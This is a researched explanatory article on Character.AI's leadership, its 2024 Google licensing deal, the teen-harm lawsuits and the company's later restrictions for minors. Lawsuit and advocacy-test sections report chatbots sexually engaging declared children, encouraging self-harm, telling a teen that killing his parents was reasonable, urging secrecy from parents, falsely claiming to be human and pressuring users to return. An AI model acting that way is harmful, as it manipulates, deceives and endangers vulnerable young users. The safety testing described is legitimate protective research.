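# Character.AI's leaders and the settlement of the teen-harm lawsuits with Google

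## Character.AI's founders, its deal with Google and its later chief executives

Character.AI is an online platform where people talk with chatbots that play invented characters. The company that runs it, Character Technologies, Inc., is usually called Character.AI too. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, started the company in November 2021 and opened the platform to the public in September 2022. From October 2024, families sued the company, its founders and Google over the deaths of teenagers and harm to others. In January 2026 the parties agreed in principle to settle five of those suits, but still had to complete the final papers. They did not disclose the terms, and no court ruled on whether the chatbots had caused the harm. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

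The founders left two months before the first of these suits was filed, and three other people have run the company since. The product the families complained about was largely the work of people who had already left.

### What the platform offers and who uses it

Every character runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word, which lets it converse about almost anything. Character.AI built one general model, and users create the characters by inventing a persona or borrowing a figure from history or fiction. They can talk to a character privately or share it with others. Fortune (2024) reported that there were millions of these chatbots, including Napoleon Bonaparte, Goku from *Dragon Ball Z* and Shazeer.

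In April 2023, Shazeer explained on the No Priors podcast episode *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023) why users should invent the personalities. He said assistants such as Siri and Alexa are boring because they present a single personality to everyone and so have to avoid offending anyone. Letting users invent the personalities solves that problem. He said people used the site for text adventures, video game and anime characters, and imitations of public figures, and that fans could now get answers from characters they had previously only followed. He also said that many users were lonely or troubled and needed someone to talk to, and that people would use a video game character as a therapist. Those who sent a message on a given day spent about two hours on the site.

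Much of that list is teenage culture, which probably explains much of its appeal to young people. The share of users who are minors is harder to determine. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a separate suit by the state, reports more than 20 million monthly users but does not break them down by age. A better clue is that the company's interim chief executive told staff in September 2024 that user growth had slowed partly because of the back-to-school season, according to messages obtained by The Information, a technology news outlet. Its reporters also found that some of the chatbots had become popular with teenagers for romantic roleplay.

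### Why the founders left Google, and what they said about risk

The Chinese outlet Huxiu recounted in *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026) that Shazeer gave up graduate study at Berkeley in 2000 to join Google and moved to its deep-learning group in 2012. In 2017 he and seven colleagues published the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Shazeer told No Priors that De Freitas had wanted to build chatbots since his childhood in Brazil. At Google, De Freitas began one called Meena in the 20% of working time that employees could spend on their own projects. He recruited colleagues who neglected their day jobs to help, and begged others for computing quota. Shazeer joined in, and they moved Meena onto much larger models. It became a sensation inside the company, which renamed it LaMDA.

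Google would not release it. When asked why, Shazeer guessed that large companies worry about products "that can say anything" and weigh the risks against the potential gains. He was blunter that September in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), a conversation with Sarah Wang of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had led a $150 million investment in his company. He said there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun."

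Character.AI's founders left Google before June 2022, when one of Google's engineers, Blake Lemoine, declared LaMDA sentient. Their company was already seven months old by then, and Shazeer told No Priors that the two had left before the Lemoine affair. Kentucky's attorney general reverses the order, alleging that Google decided against a release after Lemoine's claim and that the founders then left to sell something similar. His wider allegation, that they knew of Google's misgivings, does not depend on the date, and Shazeer's own account supports it.

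He told Wang that the company's goal was to be "an AGI company," one working towards artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what a human mind can. Companionship came first because he thought it could launch sooner than other uses. He said a chatbot doctor would take a long time to launch because it must not give false information, whereas "friends you can do really fast," since a friend is entertainment and may make things up. He wanted to push ahead at once, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems." When Wang contrasted this with the standard for self-driving cars, he asked what standard anyone applies to a comic book.

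The risk he had in mind there was factual error. He did not discuss with Wang whether an attentive companion might harm a lonely person by being persuasive or always available, and neither of them mentioned children. Yet he knew that lonely and troubled people were using the product, and on No Priors he called its use for emotional support and relationships "terrific." Both interviews were friendly conversations with investors in the company, and he gave them before any family had sued.

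The plaintiffs have emphasized such remarks. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died in 2024 and who brought the first of the suits, cited several of them to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025). The No Priors transcript confirms one of them, that the founders wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can." She also said that Shazeer had bragged of a platform designed to "replace your mom," citing a February 2023 podcast titled "Replacing Google – and your mom." She did not quote the surrounding words, so it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it.

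### The warnings before the deal

In early 2025, Kalley Huang and Paris Martineau reported in The Information that some of Character.AI's own employees had worried, before the 2024 Google deal, about how the products were affecting children. TBPN Digest (2025), a second-hand summary of their report, adds that Google warned the company at the start of 2024 that it might remove the app from its Play store over safety concerns. If so, Google knew of specific problems with the app months before it paid for the technology behind it, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence for such an important claim.

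Harrison Dupré reported in *Before Google Was Blamed for the Suicide of a Teen Chatbot User* that, months before the deal, Google researchers published a paper on the dangers of AI companions in general, in which they cautioned that a user could be "persuaded to take their own life." The paper makes it difficult to argue that nobody in the industry could have foreseen the danger. It does not prove that the researchers had Character.AI's app in mind, or that the people negotiating with the company had read the paper.

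### What Google paid for in August 2024

By the summer of 2024, the company's early lead was shrinking. Huang had reported that bigger rivals were moving into its market, and Fortune repeated a report that Elon Musk's xAI was considering buying the company. According to a report reproduced on Techyes, Shazeer's team was still interviewing candidates for chief operating officer and chief product officer a week before the Google deal was announced.

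Character.AI announced on Friday 2 August 2024 that its founders and some of its researchers were joining Google, according to Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024), published that day. Some later accounts, including Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026), put this in September. The August date is correct, as Potter Anderson (2024), the law firm that acted for Google in Delaware, also published a notice of the agreement on 13 August. The confusion probably arose because the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the price only in late September, in Kruppa and Thomas's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius* (2024).

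Google received a non-exclusive licence to the company's language model technology as it existed at the time, so Character.AI could keep using the technology and license it to others. Most of the staff stayed at Character.AI. About 30 researchers went to Google with the founders, according to a report that Steamdeveloper reproduced.

SiliconANGLE (2024), citing The Information, reported that investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price at the last funding round. That round had valued the company at $1 billion, which fits the $2.5 billion valuation that Verdict (2025) gives for the deal. The Journal's $2.7 billion figure covers Google's whole payment. The difference may include the "increased funding" that the company said it would receive, but this is a guess. According to the report on Techyes, employees who stayed were paid cash at the same valuation for the shares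 they already owned outright, and were to receive more as the rest of their stock grants matured. Entrepreneur's *Google Is Paying $2.7 Billion to Reportedly Rehire an Early Employee*, citing the Journal, reported that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars.

Character Technologies kept the app and remained a separate business with its own management; Google did not buy the company. That separation is one reason Google's responsibility for the product became so contested once the families sued.

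It is unclear how much Google wanted the technology. The Journal reported that people inside Google widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for the payment, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Bring Back an AI Genius* (2024). Google's AI staff told the newspaper that they did not know what the company would do with the technology it had licensed, according to the text that paserbyp (2024) reposted. Microsoft and Amazon had recently struck similar deals with the start-ups Inflection and Adept. Such deals let a company bring in researchers without waiting for regulators, as it might have to in a formal acquisition.

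That feature drew the attention of the US Justice Department. In May 2025, *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025) reported that antitrust officials were examining whether Google had structured the agreement to avoid a merger review. The report relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the confidential inquiry, who did not describe any charges. In January 2026, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces merger law, was beginning to examine such hiring deals in general, according to an interview with its chairman, Andrew Ferguson.

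Shazeer returned to Google as a vice president and became a co-leader of Gemini, its main AI model. He stayed for less than two years, announcing on 18 June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Quartz (2026) and ITWeb printed his statement, and Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) confirmed the move the following week. Huxiu reported that OpenAI's Mark Chen welcomed him as the company's head of architecture research. Fortune (2026) described De Freitas in January 2026 as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

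### Three successors in two years

Shazeer had been chief executive from the start, with De Freitas as president. On the day of the announcement, Dominic Perella, the company's general counsel, became interim chief executive. Perella had joined in mid-2023 from Snap, the maker of Snapchat, according to Tech Monitor. Days later he faced about 100 employees at a retreat in Napa, California. They had known him only as the company's lawyer, and he expected them to yell at him, Bloomberg wrote in *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025). He was still in charge when Megan Garcia sued that October.

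Karandeep Anand took over in June 2025, and Perella became chief legal officer. Anand had been president of Brex, a financial technology company, and before that had run business products at Meta and worked at Microsoft for 15 years. He had already advised Character.AI's board for nine months, People Matters reported in *Character.AI names Karandeep Anand as CEO*, so he had been involved since roughly the time of the first suits. His opening letter to users promised better memory for the characters and a "less overbearing" content filter, because the existing one too often blocked harmless things. Five months later he barred everyone under 18 from open-ended conversation with characters.

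Anand's larger change was to drop the founders' ambition. In a *Wired* interview that Futurism summarised, he said the company "gave up" on it. Character.AI had largely stopped building its own language models and relied on openly available ones, such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama. That left entertainment as its focus. Anand preferred to call the platform a place for roleplay and rejected the word "companion." He also said his six-year-old daughter enjoyed the app, though the company's rules did not allow users that young.

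The break was less sharp than he made it sound. Shazeer had also called the product entertainment, though he saw it as a way to fund and improve a more general intelligence. The retreat from in-house models began with the 2024 Google deal, when the company announced that it might use "externally available" models, VentureBeat reported. Without its leading researchers, it had little prospect of keeping up with the large laboratories. But the change removed much of what investors had paid for. In 2023 Wang had praised the company because users' conversations would continually improve its own model, and a business that offers characters built on other companies' models doesn't have that advantage.

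On 18 September 2026, Disney named Anand its first company-wide chief technology officer. He would leave Character.AI and report to Disney's chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, from 2 October. A year earlier, Disney had sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney characters without permission, according to *Disney taps AI executive Karandeep Anand as first tech chief* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Disney names Character.AI's chief executive as its first CTO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Disney also complained that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative and dangerous to children. Character.AI removed them within days. The company told users in *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026) that Anand expected some of its technical staff to go with him, which would make him its second chief executive in just over two years to take engineers to a much larger company.

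The announcement did not name a successor. Colin Adams was chief executive when the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on the court filings and was published by Bot Mutiny, a little-known site. By then he had held the post for at most a little over three weeks.

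## What the families alleged and how the defendants answered

Megan Garcia filed the first suit in federal court in Orlando, Florida, on 22 October 2024. She sued Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. All of them asked the court to dismiss the case, and on 21 May 2025 Judge Conway let most of it go ahead. The *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) contains no findings about what happened to Garcia's son, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers only whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

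### What Garcia said happened to her son

Garcia alleged that Sewell Setzer downloaded Character.AI on 14 April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and some of the conversations were sexual. He also used a character that claimed to be a licensed therapist. Garcia alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room, quit the junior varsity basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character and felt he had fallen in love with it.

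His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder but did not know about the app and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024 they took his phone away for the rest of the school year. He found it five days later and told the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. The character asked him to do so as soon as possible, and he died shortly afterwards. The court's order misprints the year as 2025, but ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* confirms that he died in February 2024.

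Garcia told the Senate that the platform had no means of protecting her son or alerting an adult when he confided suicidal thoughts. The chatbot's reply may have been only the next line of a romantic role-play, which a language model could produce without understanding what he meant, but that would not answer her complaint. She also said that he wrote other messages in his last minutes, which her lawyers had read but she had not, because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

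### What she had to prove

Garcia's central claim was strict product liability, which in Florida requires a plaintiff to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. She alleged that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or block indecent content, and imitated people too well. She said its characters stuttered, appeared to be typing, and often insisted that they were real.

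A second product claim, failure to warn, required Garcia to show that the lack of a warning led to the injury. The defendants objected that she had not described any habit of monitoring Sewell's technology or reading warnings. Judge Conway knew of no legal authority requiring her to do so, and found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept him off the app had she known the dangers.

The negligence claim was harder to sustain because the defendants had to owe Sewell a duty of care. Florida law does not usually hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of her son. The judge instead based the duty on the rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take precautions. Garcia also claimed negligence *per se*, in which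 breaking a statute takes the place of ordinary carelessness, under a law that forbids simulating sexual acts live online for a viewer under 16. The judge let this claim proceed but noted that both sides had offered only conclusory statements on whether the law covered the chats.

Wrongful death law lets an estate and close relatives recover for a death caused by someone else's wrong, so the wrongful death claim depended on the others, and the judge did not analyse it separately. For the deceptive trade practices claim, Garcia had to identify a deceptive act that caused actual damage, in the detail courts require for fraud. She pointed to characters that denied being chatbots and others that posed as mental health professionals. The judge accepted that Garcia had alleged Sewell believed the characters were real, but noted that she had never specifically alleged he thought the therapists were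 licensed. A claim for unjust enrichment, over Sewell's subscription fees and personal data, also survived.

The only claim that failed was intentional infliction of emotional distress. It requires outrageous conduct, which in Florida typically means offensive physical contact, and the conduct must target the plaintiff or happen in her presence. Sewell's conversations had all taken place on his devices, without his mother's knowledge. Alphabet also left the case, at Garcia's request.

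### Four more families

Two families filed the second suit in federal court in Marshall, Texas, on 9 December 2024, on behalf of a 17-year-old and an 11-year-old identified in court papers as J.F. and B.R. They alleged that the chatbots had sexually exploited both children and had told J.F. that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. They also accused Character.AI of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. They asked the court to take Character.AI offline until the defendants could show they had fixed it.

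J.F.'s mother, A.F., testified at the same Senate hearing as Garcia, on 16 September 2025. *Testimony of A.F.* (A.F., 2025) describes a happy, social boy with autism who downloaded the app in 2023. By her account, within months he developed paranoia and daily panic attacks, lost 20 pounds and harmed himself. She said she found conversations on his phone in which chatbots encouraged the self-harm, persuaded him not to seek help and turned him against his parents and their church. He was living in a residential treatment centre when she testified.

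A.F. also described a defence that played no part in the Florida ruling. She said the company argued that her son had accepted its terms at 15, and that these required private arbitration and capped its liability at $100. According to her, the company warned the family of years of appeals if they refused to arbitrate, then refused to take part once the family had started arbitration. This is only the family's account. If the cap had held, the Texas claims would have been almost worthless, however strong the evidence about the chatbots.

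Three more suits followed that same week. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which had also brought the first two, described them in a press release (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2025). The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, filed theirs in federal court in Denver on 15 September, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Juliana died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell. Her parents alleged that chatbots had drawn her into sexually explicit conversations and cut her off from family and friends, and that she had told the chatbots several times that she planned to take her life.

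The parents of another 13-year-old, "T.S.", sued in the same court. Their daughter needed a phone for a medical condition, but they had blocked internet access and vetted her apps with Family Link, Google's parental control service. In August 2025 they found that she had been using Character.AI anyway, and they alleged that obscene conversations had left her isolated and confused. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) dates the three complaints to Monday and Tuesday, 15 and 16 September.

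The New York suit was filed on the Tuesday in the federal court for the Northern District of New York, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. It concerned a 15-year-old, "Nina". Her mother alleged that chatbots engaged Nina in sexual role-play and that one told Nina her mother was mistreating her. In December 2024, the mother read about Sewell's death and permanently blocked the app. Nina then attempted suicide and survived.

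### The company's defence

Character.AI mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred every claim. In January 2025 its lawyers wrote that the suit would violate the rights of users "to engage in and receive protected speech," as quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. This argument relies on the public's right to hear or read things regardless of who or what produces them, so it does not require a chatbot to have rights.

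Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she did not accept that the chatbots' output was speech. The company had likened the output to dialogue with video game characters and conversation on social media, both of which the First Amendment covers. The judge wanted to know what the output had in common with them that made it expressive, and in her view the defendants never explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech."

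The judge drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about content moderation. Barrett suggested that an algorithm written to remove posts supporting a certain view carries out the choice of the platform's owners, but if the owners let a language model decide what is hateful, perhaps no person has made an expressive choice. The judge thought Character.AI looked more like the second case, and she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that its output was speech.

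Garcia overstated the ruling when she told the Senate that the court had so far rejected the company's free speech arguments, since the judge left the main question open. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had joined a brief in the case, called the ruling a "punt" in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. She feared that denying protection to chatbot output would let governments restrict the viewpoints people can get from it. Matthew Bergman, who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, answered that the output isn't meant to communicate a person's thoughts. His argument is probably weaker for Character.AI than for a general assistant, because users write many of the personas. But Garcia alleged that even those personas depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

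The company asked for permission to appeal immediately. FIRE, a free speech organisation, supported the request. Its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis "cursory" and argues that AI output deserves the same protection as expression made with any other tool. According to Mealey's *Family* (2025), the family replied that the issue might be important but that resolving it would do little to move the case forward. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reported that Judge Conway refused permission in July, partly because the case would continue even if the company won the appeal.

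The company's other main argument was that Character.AI is a service and so falls outside product liability. Courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products, including in suits that blamed violence on a video game. Judge Conway held that the app was a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She drew on a Florida case in which a trial court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product after a Lyft driver, allegedly distracted by the app, hit someone.

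That line is easy to draw for a missing age check but much harder for a character's human mannerisms, which consist largely of the words it produces. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. At trial, the company would surely have replied that if anything hurt Sewell, it was what the characters said.

### Google's part

Google did not run the app, so Garcia argued that it was liable as a component supplier. In Florida, a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in building the component into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI began at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and, from May 2023, computing power without which the product would not have existed. Judge Conway said it would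 not be enough if Character.AI had only used similar technology that Google had made public, but allowed the claim to proceed because Garcia had alleged more than that.

Three months later Shazeer gave a sworn account that, if true, would badly weaken this theory. Garcia attached it to her Senate testimony. Shazeer said that he and his colleagues had built a new model from research he had published openly at Google, using none of Google's secret code or data. He also said that Microsoft and Oracle had supplied most of the computing power until March 2023, when Google won the contract against a competitor. Shazeer was both a defendant and a Google employee when he gave this account, and no trial tested it.

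Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character.AI. To be liable, Google had to know about the wrongdoing and give substantial help; overlooking warning signs would not be enough. The judge thought that Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA made its knowledge plausible. As evidence of help, she noted that Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character.AI's needs, rather than offering a service open to anyone, as social media companies do. The argument about knowledge seems weaker, because Google could have known that its own chatbot was risky without knowing that another company was selling a defective one. Google's reported threat in early 2024 to remove the app from its Play store would be more direct evidence, but that report is second-hand, and the threat may have come after Sewell's death that February.

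Google said throughout that it had nothing to do with the product. After the September suits, Gold's *More families sue Character.AI developer* quoted a spokesperson who called the two companies "completely separate, unrelated" and denied that Google had ever designed or managed Character.AI's technology. Some of the new plaintiffs also blamed Google for the app's age rating and for the failure of Family Link. The spokesperson replied that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings. The companies are separate in that each has its own management, but "unrelated" is inaccurate given the cloud contract, the licence and the founders' return to Google.

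### Whether a Florida court could judge the founders

A court needs personal jurisdiction, or legal power over a defendant, before it can decide a claim against them. Shazeer swore that he had never lived or done business in Florida. Garcia conceded that the usual rules gave the court no power over either founder. She relied instead on the "alter ego" theory, under which a court may treat a company and its owner as one and count the company's dealings in the state as the owner's.

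Florida courts rarely treat a company and its owners as one, because a main purpose of forming a company is to limit its owners' liability. The plaintiff must show that the owner dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that the owner used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury. Garcia's complaint never used the phrase "alter ego," and the founders said they had not realised she was making the argument. Judge Conway thought Garcia's allegations "conceivably could support" it, gave her time to gather evidence on the point, and let the founders renew their motions after 90 days.

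MLex's *Character.AI co-founders argue they don't belong in Florida lawsuit over teen's suicide* (2025) reported on 19 August 2025 that the two had made this argument in separate motions. Shazeer's lawyers argued that Garcia's theory for including him in the suit works only through a company resident in Florida, while Character Technologies is a Delaware corporation with its main office in California. They said the company had its own board, accountants and payroll, and that outside investors had supplied nearly all its money. They denied that he had founded it to escape Google's safety rules, and added that doing so would not be the kind of misconduct that lets a court disregard a company's separate legal status. They also said the harm Garcia alleged came from a product, not from any abuse of the corporate form.

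The family answered Shazeer on 8 September. Their lawyers cited a 2021 federal appeals decision that applied the theory to the owner of an out-of-state company. They also argued that the court did not need the theory, because Shazeer had personally directed harmful conduct at people in Florida. They described him as chief executive, sole director and majority shareholder of a company set up to release what Google would not. To show that he knew the risks, they cited a 2022 paper on LaMDA that he co-wrote, which named safety as a major challenge. They added a statement from Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, about her warnings there in 2020.

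Shazeer's own remarks in 2023 about the caution of large companies give some support to the family's account of his motives. Their argument that he controlled the company looks weaker. Shazeer swore that he became a minority shareholder when an investment round closed in March 2023, and that a partner from the lead investor, Andreessen Horowitz, joined the board soon afterwards. If those dates are right, his control was greatest before Sewell started using the app that April. The family's lawyers also overstated the May ruling when they wrote that the judge had already found their alter ego claim viable.

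The court gave the founders permission to file replies on 15 September, according to Mealey's *Character Technologies Defendants Belong In Florida Court, Family Says* (2025). In December, Capriel (2025) reported in *Character.AI Exec Can't Exit Teen's Suicide Suit, Mom Argues* that Garcia had again urged the court to keep "the co-founder" in the case. The co-founder was probably Shazeer, because Garcia argued that he had essentially controlled the company, and her lawyers had described De Freitas in September as a minority shareholder. The dated coverage in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* includes no ruling on either founder's motion before news of the settlement on 7 January 2026, so Judge Conway had apparently not decided by then whether her court had jurisdiction over either man.

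## The changes Character.AI made for users under 18

While its lawyers were asking the Florida court to dismiss Garcia's suit, Character.AI was changing the product she had complained about. At first it tried to make teenagers' conversations with the characters safer. A year later it barred everyone under 18 from open-ended chat, meaning conversations with a character that follow no fixed story and have no set end.

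### Notices, filters and a separate model

Character.AI announced its first measures on 22 October 2024, the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reported that the company linked to them in a post on X offering condolences to the family. A pop-up would direct users to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline when the system detected words related to suicide or self-harm, and a second notice would appear after an hour on the platform. The company also strengthened its reminders that the characters are not real people, removed some characters, and adjusted its model to show minors less suggestive material.

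A filter that looks for particular words misses the same idea phrased differently. In the last exchange Garcia described, her son talked about coming home, which such a filter would probably have missed. Even when the pop-up works, it refers a teenager to a helpline but doesn't alert an adult. The hourly notice was even weaker, because users could ignore it and keep chatting. Sensor Tower, an analytics firm, estimated that the average user spent 98 minutes a day on the app in 2024, so an hour of use was not unusual.

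Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, the month two families sued in Texas. The company's guidelines, which ConductAtlas reproduces, describe "additional and more conservative classifiers," programs that check the model's responses for forbidden content. Teenagers also had access to fewer characters. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported that the company had also restricted the editing of chatbots' replies. A user who rewrote a mild reply as a suggestive one could lead the character to continue that way.

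All these protections for teenagers depended on the birth date a user typed in, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 got the adult model. The company did not ask users to verify the date, Duffy noted in *Here’s how Character.AI’s new CEO plans to address fears around kids’ use*, a CNN interview with Karandeep Anand soon after he became chief executive.

However, many minors had given their real age. Georgetown Law (2025) studied Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI under a Colorado privacy law that places extra duties on platforms that know a user is a minor or wilfully disregard it. The study identified five practices that affect what platforms could know about this, starting with having users declare their age at sign-up. So Character.AI could not plausibly have claimed to be unaware that it was serving children, and it had acknowledged that it was by creating a model for teens.

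In March 2025, Character.AI introduced its first tool for parents, a weekly email report of how long their teenager spent on the platform, which characters they talked to most and how long they spent with each. The report did not show what the characters said. Teenagers had to set it up themselves by adding a parent's email address to their account. Researchers from ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group, found that the sign-up process did not offer this option, so teenagers had to look for it.

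Many parents had no reason to ask about AI chatbots because they didn't know their teenagers used them. Torney (2025) told the Senate, on behalf of the family media ratings group Common Sense Media, that about seven in ten teenagers reported using AI chatbots, but only 37% of their parents knew.

### What testers found on children's accounts

Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab had already tested the platform using accounts modelled on teenagers. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* concluded that users could easily get around both the age gates on companion apps and Character.AI's protections for teenagers.

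The most detailed test came in September 2025, in *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, which ParentsTogether Action produced with another advocacy group, the Heat Initiative. Adult researchers created accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15. They registered the 12-year-old as 13, the minimum age, but had her tell every character she was 12. For each child, they chose ten characters that suited the child's interests and had at least 5,000 previous interactions each. They talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes, stating the child's age within the first five. They then dropped the characters that gave only perfunctory replies and held longer conversations with the remaining 26.

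In about 50 hours, the researchers recorded 669 harmful responses, roughly one every five minutes. They counted each response once, however many sentences it had, and sorted them into five categories.

| Category | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
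| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

Characters with adult personas simulated sexual acts with researchers posing as children, and several told them to hide the relationship from their parents. One advised a supposed 13-year-old how to hide that she had stopped taking prescribed antidepressants. Others insisted they were human. When the researchers took breaks, many characters sent messages urging them to return.

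This is strong evidence that the December 2024 protections did not work reliably. The accounts belonged to declared minors, the children repeated their ages in the chat, and the characters were popular. But the test does not show that real teenagers met something harmful every five minutes. The researchers brought up sensitive subjects in some conversations, and they dropped dull characters, which left more time for the most responsive ones. They were also looking for harm, as they should in a safety test, whereas a teenager might spend the evening on a detective story.

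Nobody outside the company seems to have measured how often real teenagers met such content. Common Sense Media's surveys covered the use of AI companions in general, and the families' lawsuits describe a handful of children who came to serious harm. Independent reviewers could get a much better answer by reading a random sample of minors' chats from Character.AI's logs. They could see both how common harmful replies were and how often the teenager had prompted them.

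### The pressure on the company in autumn 2025

Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children that covered seven companies, including Character.AI. The commission ordered the companies to explain how they test for and limit harm to young users. Such orders require companies to answer but don't accuse them of breaking the law. In the same month, Garcia and A.F. testified to the Senate, and three more families sued.

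California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October. Since January 2026, it has required operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is artificial, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue.

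The right to sue under SB 243 made it riskier for Character.AI to keep a large number of known minors on a product that had just done very badly in tests. The law did not require Character.AI to stop minors from chatting, and the company's hourly notice was already more frequent than the law's three-hour reminder.

Effie Webb, a journalist at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, also tested Character.AI. She found characters modelled on school shooters and extremists, and a "doctor" and a "therapist" that implied they were human. The Spark, the Bureau's newsletter, noted that the company announced its ban a week after her story and called the speed of the response "almost unheard of" in the industry. Her story may have influenced the timing, but a week is very little time to plan a new age-checking system, so the company had probably begun work before the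 story appeared.

### How the ban worked

Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for users under 18 on 29 October 2025. It immediately limited them to two hours a day and said it would lower the limit in steps to zero by 25 November. After that date, minors could no longer create chatbots or talk to them, but could still read their old conversations, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*.

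The company could apply this immediately to users who had given their true age. To find the others, it introduced age assurance, methods of estimating or checking a user's age. The Verge's *Character ai under 18 chat ban* described a model, built by the company, that would classify new and existing users by the kinds of characters they choose to talk to, along with other data from the site or third parties.

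When the model classifies someone as under 18, the company immediately moves that person to the teen version. An adult who is misclassified must prove their age through Persona, an outside verification service. According to PiunikaWeb, this requires a selfie and then, if the selfie is inconclusive, a government identity document. Most adults would therefore never have to show a document, but misclassified adults lose access before they can appeal.

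Any such model will mistake some adults for teenagers, because plenty of adults enjoy anime and video game characters. It will also mistake some teenagers for adults, because they prefer characters that appeal mainly to adults. If the company sets the model to catch more of those teenagers, it will send more adults to Persona. No published test appears to have measured how often the model makes either mistake.

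PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that on 25 November, the day the ban took full effect, Character.AI was asking only accounts in the United States to verify their age. Elsewhere, a minor who had given a false birth date could probably keep chatting for some time. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, formally demanded information from the company in October 2025. It reported that Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026 and had removed the chat function from its under-18 version.

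Minors could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, though Anand acknowledged to The Verge that those features had been a small part of the platform. Futurism's *Scratch That* noted that the company was still "working" on its new under-18 experience when it announced the ban. The company also promised to fund an independent non-profit, the AI Safety Lab.

### Anand's reasons

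Anand presented the ban as leadership. He told the *New York Times* that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment" and that there were better ways to serve them. He told CNBC he hoped the decision "raises the bar for everybody else." In its announcement, the company cited questions from regulators and recent news reports. It also called its steps "more conservative than our peers," a phrase quoted in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

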